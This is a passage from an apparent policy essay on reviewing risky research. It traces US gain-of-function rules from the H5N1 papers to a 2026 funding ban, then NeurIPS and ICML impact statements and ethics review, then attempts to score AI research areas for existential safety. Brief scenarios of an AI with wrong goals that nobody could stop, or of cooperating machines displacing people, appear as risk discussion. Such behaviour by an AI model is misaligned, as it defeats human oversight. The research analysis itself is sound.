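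The majority said they reversed their position partly because they now thought the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They also cited new information about the virus in nature, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains. And they worried that withholding the results would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he believed a better understanding of the public health implications had influenced the board.

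The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, and both papers were in print by the end of June. According to the National Academies, Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, noted that the journals, the authors and NIH did not follow the board's original advice.

### How experts divided over the same evidence

The board had revised papers and new data in March, so its reversal alone does not show poor judgement. The 12-to-6 vote is more revealing, because the 18 voting members interpreted Fouchier's results differently despite having the same manuscript and taking part in the same meeting.

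| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would the paper help public health? | Yes, it could improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Perhaps, but not soon, because existing surveillance could not catch such a virus in time |

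The two sides had largely the same values. The minority agreed that global cooperation mattered and that officials needed a way to share sensitive results. The two sides disagreed partly about what the paper showed, even though its authors were there to answer questions, and partly about what other people would do with the results.

The outcome for Fouchier's paper depended on who was asked. Two members picked at random from the 18 would have voted the same way on it only 53 per cent of the time, and a random panel of three would have opposed publishing it about a quarter of the time. Any panel drawn from the board would have backed Kawaoka's paper. Two votes are too few to establish how reliably reviewers agree on such judgements, but they suggest that agreement varies a great deal, even between papers on the same subject.

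Neither vote decided whether the research had a positive impact overall. The board's rule was to favour publication unless the information could be directly misused to cause a significant near-term danger, or no benefit could justify the risks. So a member could have wished that nobody had done the experiments and still voted to publish. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers since, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the minority warned only that harm was possible.

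The board concluded that funders should deal with such risks early in a project, before a manuscript is ready. It also wanted a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone did more such experiments, and noted that no guidelines for such an analysis existed.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, three British funders had adopted procedures earlier, in 2005, for reviewing grant applications for research that could be misused: the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. The paper adds that little was said publicly about how these reviews worked in practice.

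The US government issued its own policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. It told agencies to look for projects that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants for such experiments to stop voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed.

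During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study quantified the risk of accidents but assessed the benefits only qualitatively, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. Even with a large budget and only a few well-defined experiments to assess, the analysts did not produce even a rough estimate of N in the formula N = p·s − q·a.

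NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for funding work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful, and that are likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. If a proposal seemed likely to create, transfer or use one, the funding agency referred it to a panel at the department. The panel had to judge whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It could recommend funding, funding with changes, or refusal.

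This was an explicit test of whether a project was worth its dangers, but by 2021 the panel had reviewed only about three projects. Those it approved included new influenza work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Critics concluded that NIH was referring too few proposals. Defenders could answer that such research is rare, or that applicants had learned to avoid it. The number of reviews is consistent with all three explanations, and it is far too small to test whether the panel's judgements predicted actual outcomes.

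### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In 2024 the government combined its rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into one policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, and NIH (2025) told grant holders to expect it then. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring a stricter replacement. In June, NIH ended support for projects that met the order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and were run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It suspended support for all other projects that met the definition.

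In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

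| US policy | What triggers it | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | One of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, combined with one of seven kinds of experiment | Funding with safeguards or changes, or no funding |
| 2014 pause | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | No new funding, with some exemptions |
| 2017 framework | Creating, transferring or using an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Funding, funding with changes, or refusal |
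| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that could lead to one of seven listed outcomes and to serious harm to society | A ban, or funding after review |

The ban was in force at the start of December 2026, but the process for clearing borderline projects apparently was not. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects already flagged stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either mid-November or mid-January. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, with entries up to 16 November, still described the guidance as something to watch for. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects have been paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

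### Who decides under the 2026 policy

A project's lead researcher must decide whether it might fall under the policy and attest to the answer in writing. The seven outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. To fall under the policy, the project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include damage to the economy or the environment. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

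If the researcher thinks the project may qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the university helps write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These documents go to one independent body that serves all federal agencies. Its members are to include specialists in biology, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics. The body is to make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases, and the agency makes the final decision.

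Research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, is banned if it could also cause serious harm to society. Research that could only potentially produce one may go ahead after review if the independent body is satisfied that it stays outside the banned category. The body therefore mostly decides which category a project belongs in, because the government has already judged that research in the banned category does more harm than good. But under a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, the benefit of research that helps to develop treatments or vaccines should be weighed against the possible harm, so some projects may still need the judgement of net impact that the categories were meant to settle in advance.

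The 2026 policy has stricter rules on honesty than section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which lets applicants assert that they foresee no risk to society. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered. Researchers and their universities can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money for a false statement, or for failing to recognise and report dangerous work.

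Penalties like these should make researchers more candid, but they may also make them avoid any research near the boundary. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in the magazine article reposted by Huxiu that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of dangerous pathogen experiments, thought the policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent disease.

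The government answers, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that a single clear standard has replaced several "complex and subjective policies". Having one review body for all agencies is simpler. But a researcher can quickly check a list of pathogens, whereas predicting "significant negative societal consequences" requires judgement about events far outside the laboratory. The paused tuberculosis projects illustrate this difficulty. Tuberculosis kills very many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics doubt that these projects carry the kind of risk the ban was written for.

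The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a U.S. Senate committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Because the board would be set up by statute, a later president could not abolish it by executive order.

### What journals do with risky manuscripts

Journals can refuse a paper if they judge that publishing it would do more harm than good, and some large publishers state in their policies that they will. The available evidence suggests that journals almost never refuse papers for this reason.

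*One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that answered, about 12 (7.7 per cent) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8 per cent) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Editors therefore probably received more dual-use manuscripts than they reported, and the 245 journals that did not reply may have been even less attentive to the problem.

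ASM set up a committee after the H5N1 dispute to give flagged papers extra review by a varied group of experts. According to the National Academies, the committee has asked authors to make changes but has not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* similarly finds that editors have almost always published potentially dangerous results in full. They usually ask for more detail about safety precautions and often add an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

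A record of no refusals could mean that truly dangerous manuscripts are very rare, or that small changes are enough to make them safe. It could also mean that editors are reluctant to refuse good science, especially since authors can post a paper online themselves or send it to a less careful journal. These explanations have opposite implications for whether screening works, and the surveys can't show which is right because nobody has independently assessed the papers that passed screening. The 2026 policy leaves screening to the journals and suggests only that editors could consider stricter review for manuscripts in this area.

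### Whether AI research has a comparable trigger

Lists make pathogen review manageable. Most biologists never work with a listed virus, so under the older rules they could ignore the review, and experts could concentrate on a few proposals. The lists also reflect an earlier judgement that making certain viruses more transmissible is probably harmful, so a reviewer only has to ask whether a project would do that and whether there is a good enough reason for an exception.

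Research on general AI capability has no equally clear trigger for review. The invented university team that wants to halve the computing power needed to train a language model would use ordinary equipment and methods, and no dangerous object would be involved. A rule modelled on the seven outcomes might require review of any research that makes AI systems more capable, but much of the field normally aims to do this, so the rule would flag thousands of proposals without helping reviewers tell them apart.

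The United States is now moving away from lists even in biology. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Complaints about vagueness followed, and AI funders may face the same problem because they would have to begin with consequences. Biologists can draw on long experience of natural epidemics to imagine what an altered virus might do, but AI researchers have no comparable record of disasters and disagree far more about whether the worst outcomes are possible.

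The pathogen rules also depend heavily on public money. Universities with federal life sciences funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but organisations without such funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. An interagency group will look at ways to control private work, though according to the policy, stopping all of it would take new legislation. This gap is tolerable in a field where the government pays for much of the research. It would be much larger in AI, because the leading companies pay for their own work and a public funder's refusal would not affect them. In the formula, q would often be small, since a company would soon do the same work anyway. The funder's decision would then have little effect on the amount of harm, whether it refused or approved the proposal.

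The 2026 policy does not address the question where AI and pathogen research overlap. It does not ban purely computational research, even when the purpose is to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology through an interagency group but has not called for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

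### Thresholds as triggers

Supporters of AI regulation can reply that AI does have measurable triggers, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The threshold is crude, but developers can calculate before training begins whether they will exceed it, and only a few very expensive projects do. It also applies to private companies, and in that respect it works better than a list of pathogens.

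A compute threshold suits a regulator of companies better than a funder of research. Few academic grants could pay for a training run of that size, so almost every proposal would pass. The threshold also misses research that makes training more efficient. The transformer reduced the compute needed for training by an estimated factor of 7.2. After another advance that large, a model that once took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> and would fall below the threshold. Research that weakens the threshold in this way might need only small experiments, and so stay below it too.

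The other possible trigger is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Developers can test models for these abilities, and several companies have promised extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels. This trigger is closer to the pathogen rules because it depends on what the product could do, not on the resources used to make it. Under those rules, researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. A funder could similarly require an AI research team to run agreed tests and pause if a model showed a dangerous capability.

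Such a condition would be useful for projects that build or improve a particular model, but less useful for general methods, which mainly affect models that other people build later. The induction-heads research would probably have crossed neither threshold, because it explained how transformers work rather than producing a more powerful system. A funder worried about its influence on designs like H3 would have had to judge the proposal without a trigger.

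## Impact statements at AI conferences

Pathogen rules require review of only certain projects, but in 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a section on how the work might affect society, for better or worse. A NeurIPS paper helps an AI researcher's career much as a paper in a leading journal helps a biologist's, so the organisers had some leverage. But authors submit a paper only after doing the research, and Bernstein and colleagues designed Stanford's ethics review partly to start the discussion earlier.

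### The 2020 requirement

The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application, could write that the question was not applicable. Reviewers had to check that the statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper because of its statement alone.

A separate ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper, and a group of ethics advisers assessed flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers in the first year. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. It is unclear whether ethical concerns alone decided the four rejections.

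Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with institutional review boards, funders' impact criteria and the ethics checks at some other computing conferences, which mainly cover harm from carrying out the research. NeurIPS was unusual in asking about good and bad effects on society as a whole.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and judged that 185 papers, about 10 per cent of the total, had in effect opted out. The share was 25 per cent among theory papers and 2 per cent among papers on applications.

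They also counted words related to "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", leaving out negated uses.

| Words related to | Statements with at least one use | Average uses per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 4.6 |
| Negative | 80% | 3.6 |
| Strength | 60% | 1.3 |
| Limitation | 37% | 0.6 |

Ashurst and colleagues call these counts "a crude proxy". An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare is probably claiming a benefit, but without using any of the counted words. The counts also don't measure how serious an effect is. Nobody knows what ratio an unbiased group of authors would have produced, since most of the papers may do more good than harm.

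Reading the statements gives better evidence. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 and sorted their contents into themes. According to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues, some researchers left out negative impacts, some stated that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. The most common topics were bias (24 per cent of the sample), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent), while effects on jobs appeared in 6 per cent.

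Authors treated their work as neutral in several ways. One group expected no impacts or ethical issues that were not "well understood by now". Another wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. Some considered only new kinds of impact, and others considered only immediate impacts, such as those within six months. Work that makes existing AI methods somewhat cheaper would seem neutral by either standard, because any harm would be of a familiar kind and would come later, through systems that other people build.

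The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. GPT-3 helped lead other laboratories to build larger language models, which many people who worry about advanced AI would now consider its most important effect. Ashurst and colleagues do not list this effect among the topics the statement covered.

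### Why authors had little reason to report harm

Before the full set of statements was available, Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that researchers were judging their own work. A frank account of its dangers did little to help a paper get accepted, and could cause trouble with an employer or attract political or legal attention. Researchers therefore had reason to write about minor risks, or risks that did not threaten their own or their organisation's interests. This matters particularly in AI because companies do so much of the research. Ashurst and colleagues counted 735 papers out of 1,898 (39 per cent) with at least one author from industry.

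This could bias the statements even if authors were honest. Someone who has spent a year on a method probably believes in it and will find its benefits easier to imagine than its harms. Thinking of harms also takes time, and authors had little of it before the deadline. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of NeurIPS authors, just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on the statement, and the vast majority had spent less than two.

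Incentives may not explain all of the optimism. The official guidance was brief, and Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors confused the requirement with funders' impact statements, which ask mostly about benefits. Better instructions would fix that part of the problem. Prunkl and colleagues also proposed awarding prizes for good statements, bringing outside experts into peer review and encouraging researchers to cite other people's statements. These measures would reward authors for writing carefully about harm, but an author who concluded that their own paper was harmful on balance would still be arguing against its publication.

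### The case for reflection

One defence of the requirement is that it was meant to make researchers think, not to produce a score. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) supports this view, describing the goal of the following year's ethics review organisers as "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection". If reflection is the purpose, self-assessment is reasonable, because authors have to do the reflecting themselves.

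There is some evidence that the requirement worked. Ninety per cent of the papers had a real statement, including three quarters of the theory papers, whose authors could often have opted out. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about impact was the most valuable part, and 16 per cent of respondents had sought outside help.

None of this shows that authors later chose different projects. A form may also have little influence compared with an employer's priorities. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at companies. They found that cultures favouring innovation and speed, misconceptions about societal impact and a lack of support affected whether researchers dealt with possible harms.

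If impact statements were meant to prompt researchers to reflect, a funder should not treat a reassuring statement as evidence that the research is safe. Prunkl and colleagues warned that statements that understate risks could give readers a false sense of security.

### The checklist and the ethics reviewers

In 2021 a new group of organisers dropped the compulsory statement, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any discussion counted towards the page limit, but the organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

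The organisers also expanded the ethics review. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and aimed for two of them to read each flagged paper, even if its science was weak. The table shows the figures that NeurIPS has published.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
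| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not reported |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The 2022 figure is slightly lower than the 500 that Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*.

In 2021 the organisers rejected a main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. All eight papers accepted on conditions eventually appeared. All four 2022 papers in the table were in the datasets track, where the ethics reviewers' concerns included consent, privacy and material taken from the web. Common problems in 2021 also included datasets that their creators had withdrawn, facial recognition, and systems that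 could generate realistic false content. Often the reviewers asked only for more discussion in the paper.

The share of papers flagged fell from 4.37 per cent in 2022 to 3.77 per cent in 2023. The 2023 organisers saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the main-track figures suggest that the fall came from a change to the review form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without choosing an area of concern, and 80 of the 362 main-track flags had none. The 2023 form required one. If those 80 flags are excluded, the main-track rate rose from 2.7 per cent in 2022 to 3.2 per cent in 2023.

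### How well reviewers spotted problems

In the 2021 consistency experiment, two committees reviewed each of 882 papers. Reviewers flagged the original copy of 23 papers and the duplicate of 22, but both copies of only three. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.11, close to the 0.084 for individual reviewers in the simulated NIH panels, even though each flag here came from a whole committee.

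Ethics reviewers reading the same flagged paper agreed more often. The percentages in Bengio and colleagues imply that both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39 per cent of cases, neither did in 35 per cent, and they disagreed in the remaining 26 per cent. The alpha is about 0.49, still below Carnes and Pier's minimum of 0.67. The choice of which papers to send to ethics reviewers was a larger weakness.

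Some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers. Reviewers also missed papers that should have been flagged, so in both years the organisers searched the submissions for terms linked to known problems, such as surveillance and facial recognition. Such searches work for harms that have recognisable terms, but a search for papers that might speed up AI in general would return a large share of the conference's papers.

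### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS (2025) did not require a section on broader impacts. It told reviewers to flag questionable papers, and to reward authors for being open about possible negative effects instead of punishing them, advice it repeated in 2026. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290. It gives no figures for ethics flags or rejections. It does mention 11 cases in which the chairs reversed a decision because one of a paper's authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, which is more than the number of ethics rejections NeurIPS has reported for any year.

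The NeurIPS checklist was compulsory in 2026, and the conference could reject a paper that omitted it without review. Authors had to answer yes, no or N/A on whether their paper discussed both positive and negative impacts, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Answering "no" or "N/A" was not generally a reason for rejection, according to the author template (NeurIPS, 2026).

The handbook from NeurIPS (2026) lists eight kinds of major concern that reviewers can send to ethics review:

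- improper research on human subjects;
- data privacy, copyright and consent;
- data quality and representativeness;
- safety and security;
- discrimination, bias and unfairness;
- deception and harassment;
- environmental impact;
- human rights, including surveillance.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says such rejections are rare and limited to gross violations of its code of ethics. In past cases, authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

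### ICML and the language conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) uses a short impact statement. ICML (2024) asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects, such as a direct path to harmful applications. Authors who used copyrighted training data also had to address this in the statement. In 2026, the statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*.

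Most authors could meet the requirement without writing anything of their own. ICML's 2024 and 2025 templates offered two ready-made sentences for papers whose consequences were the usual ones for machine learning. The first stated that the paper's goal was to advance the field, and the second stated that the work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

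Conferences on language technology also review ethics. At NAACL, one of the main ones, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8 per cent) to an ethics committee in 2021 (NAACL (2021)). That rate is well above the one at NeurIPS, but the outcome was similarly mild. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances, most of which required the authors to clarify points such as how they had handled human subjects.

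### Whether faster AI progress counts as a harm

These conferences have probably never recognised faster general progress in AI as a ground for ethics review. It is not one of the eight concerns on the 2026 NeurIPS form or the seven areas on the 2021 form, and the organisers' reports for 2021 to 2023 mention no such case.

Under the NeurIPS template, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, such as better image generators making better deepfakes. But they need not point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. This exemption fits the invented university team that wants to halve the cost of training almost exactly. The team could leave out any mention of acceleration and still follow the instructions. Reviewers reserve the top score for papers that have "groundbreaking impact on one or more areas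 of AI" and no unaddressed ethical considerations.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which covers papers on language technology, leads to much the same result in a different way. It defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Making models more capable is a normal aim in the field, so an ordinary capability paper would not count as raising such an issue.

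The NeurIPS code of ethics asks authors to consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through side effects or misuse, and a reviewer could argue that faster AI progress makes this more likely. In 2023 reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for inappropriate applications and impact. Some of those reviewers might have had this concern in mind, but outsiders cannot check because NeurIPS does not publicly identify flagged papers.

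The organisers have a reasonable case for the exemption. If every paper on a general method had to mention faster progress, thousands of papers would contain the same sentence, which would not help reviewers tell them apart. Rejecting the papers would also achieve little, because NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review and publish rejected ones on the reviewing website. The reviewers' decision therefore has almost no effect on who can use a method, so q in the formula N = p·s − q·a is close to zero.

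This is a better argument against rejecting such papers than against asking about them. The hypothetical team would have to report how much computing power its method saves to show that it works. An assessor could use that figure to make a first estimate of the acceleration, a, without relying on the team to describe it as a harm. A funder would have only the team's forecast of the saving, but could still decide whether to pay for the work.

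## Attempts to rate AI research for its effect on safety

AI conferences ask authors about harm in general but don't require most of them to discuss whether their work speeds up AI progress. A few researchers who worry about advanced AI have tried to assess that effect directly. Some rated whole fields of research, and others wrote a questionnaire for researchers to answer about their own papers. A third group measured how closely models' scores on safety tests correlate with their general ability.

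### Rating whole fields

Critch and Krueger discuss each of their 29 research directions under the same headings: an analogy from human society, a scenario in which the research could help prevent human extinction, how it might support other directions, existing work to build on, and possible side effects. They do not score or rank the directions, and they call the method "highly rudimentary".

For example, their entry on transparency, which covers interpretability, compares it to requiring businesses to keep records that tax inspectors can examine. In the entry's scenario, developers look inside a powerful system before releasing it and discover that it has the wrong goals and that nobody could stop it once it was running. The side effect is that the same tools might let engineers build much more complex systems but not work on the most powerful ones, so dangerous systems would arrive sooner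 and people still could not inspect them.

The first half of that side effect happened on a small scale about two and a half years later, when the designers of H3 drew on the induction-heads research. The method therefore identified the right kind of harm in advance, but it did not estimate how likely or how large the harm would be. Critch and Krueger warn readers not to treat the side effects as forecasts.

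Some entries would help a funder set conditions on a grant. One example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets a specification. If researchers publish all their safety tests, developers may build systems that pass those tests but fail in ways the tests don't cover. Critch and Krueger suggest keeping some tests back for the final decision on whether to release a system. A funder could make this a condition of supporting the research.

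They also separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Suppose researchers learn how to make one AI system serve one person reliably. This helps researchers who study interactions among many such systems. But companies might release millions of the systems before anyone understood those interactions, which could be disastrous. Whether the original project did more good than harm would then depend on how quickly other people finished different research, which a reviewer of the proposal could not know.

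### Critch's scores

Later in 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten established research areas. The main score rates how much an area's research helps prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Other scores rate the area's educational value and how neglected it was, or would be, in 2015, 2020 and 2030. Critch calls all the scores "entirely subjective".

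| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Working out what a person wants | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
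| Side-effect minimisation | Completing a task without causing unwanted changes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and robots work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unjust treatment of people or groups | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Making AI and its developers answerable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

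The neglect scores are a rough guide to p in the formula N = p·s − q·a, because work in a neglected field is less likely to happen anyway. By these scores, a grant for interpretability would have made more difference in 2020 than a similar grant would in 2030.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores 2 out of 10, mainly because companies will most likely use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger society. Critch thinks the most useful projects teach separately trained systems to cooperate, because this could prevent destructive conflicts between them. But machines that cooperate well with each other might also shut people out and eventually replace them.

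Going by these reasons, the field could easily do more harm than good, yet Critch gives it a low positive score. Critch scores no area below 1, so a low score could mean that the work is useless or that it is dangerous, as could the REF's "unclassified" grade.

A single score also hides differences within a field. Critch thinks agent foundations research is probably good on balance when people apply it to fairness or interpretability, but not obviously good when they use it to speed up machine learning in general. A funder who relied on the score of 3 would treat both kinds of project alike.

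### Why experts disagreed with the scores

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned several of the ratings, including the 1 out of 10 for out-of-distribution robustness. Critch's reasons for that score were that companies would mostly use the progress to release AI products sooner, and that researchers in the field seldom think deeply about society and so tend not to notice the consequences of their work.

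Christiano replied that the first reason depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a system as soon as its reliability reaches 80 points. Better research brings the release date forward, but the system still has a reliability of 80. Now suppose that the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 150. Without the research it might release a system with 80 points for reliability and 70 for speed. With the research, the figures might be 85 and 65, so the public would get a safer product. (The numbers are invented.)

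Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is about right. On that view, the research produces almost no safety gain s and a small acceleration a, which would make N slightly negative. Critch did not say the effect was negative, only that the work has little direct value for humanity's long-term future. On Christiano's view, s is larger and N could well be positive.

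Researchers could investigate this factual disagreement by studying how companies have made past release decisions. Other disagreements in the thread would be harder to settle. Christiano suspected that most of the unusual ratings came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. Critch later wrote that the largest share of the danger lies in problems other than a single system having the wrong goals. Christiano put more weight on that problem and would have ranked the areas differently. If a funder consulted only one of them, that choice would partly determine the ratings it received.

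The high scores at the bottom of the table also depend on a particular theory of how research helps. Critch argues that governments find it hard to demand something companies can call impossible, so researchers who show that it is possible make regulation easier. This argument is a large part of the case for interpretability and fairness. Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that some demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. Established companies can influence regulators to adopt rules that mainly keep out competitors, and research that made such rules easier to satisfy would not necessarily make anyone safer.

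### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill out about a single paper they have written. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) The first eight of the sheet's 15 questions are about the paper's long-term effect on advanced AI. Questions 9 to 14 are about the balance between safety and general capability, and the last is for anything else.

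| Question | What the authors consider | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How the work improves safety more than general capability | Written |
| 10 | How it might speed up general capability or bring existential risks closer | Written |
| 11 | Whether it makes progress on tasks that capability researchers usually work on | Tick box |
| 12 | Whether it serves general goals such as efficiency, scalability, reasoning or planning, or helps other research towards them | Tick box |
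| 13 | Whether general intelligence or education strongly predicts how well people do at the skill in question | Tick box |
| 14 | Whether it improves safety by way of, or along with, other advances in AI | Tick box |

In Question 10, authors must argue against their own work. A tick in any of the four boxes is evidence of a capability externality, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat one answer as decisive. They do not weight or total the answers, so two reviewers could agree on every box and still reach opposite conclusions about the paper.

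The sheet works much better for general methods than the conference rules do. The hypothetical university team with the cheaper training method would have to tick box 12, because efficiency is one of the listed goals.

The right answer for the induction-heads paper is less clear. Question 12 also covers work that helps other people's research towards a general goal, and better knowledge of transformers plausibly does that. But if every insight into how models work counted, nearly all good interpretability research would get a tick, and the question would not help a funder choose between projects.

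Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, two of which they had helped write. In three of them they explain why an effect on capability does not earn a tick in box 12:

- One paper trains image classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading pictures. Related research had improved language models in general, but the sheet does not count this because it was not part of the paper.
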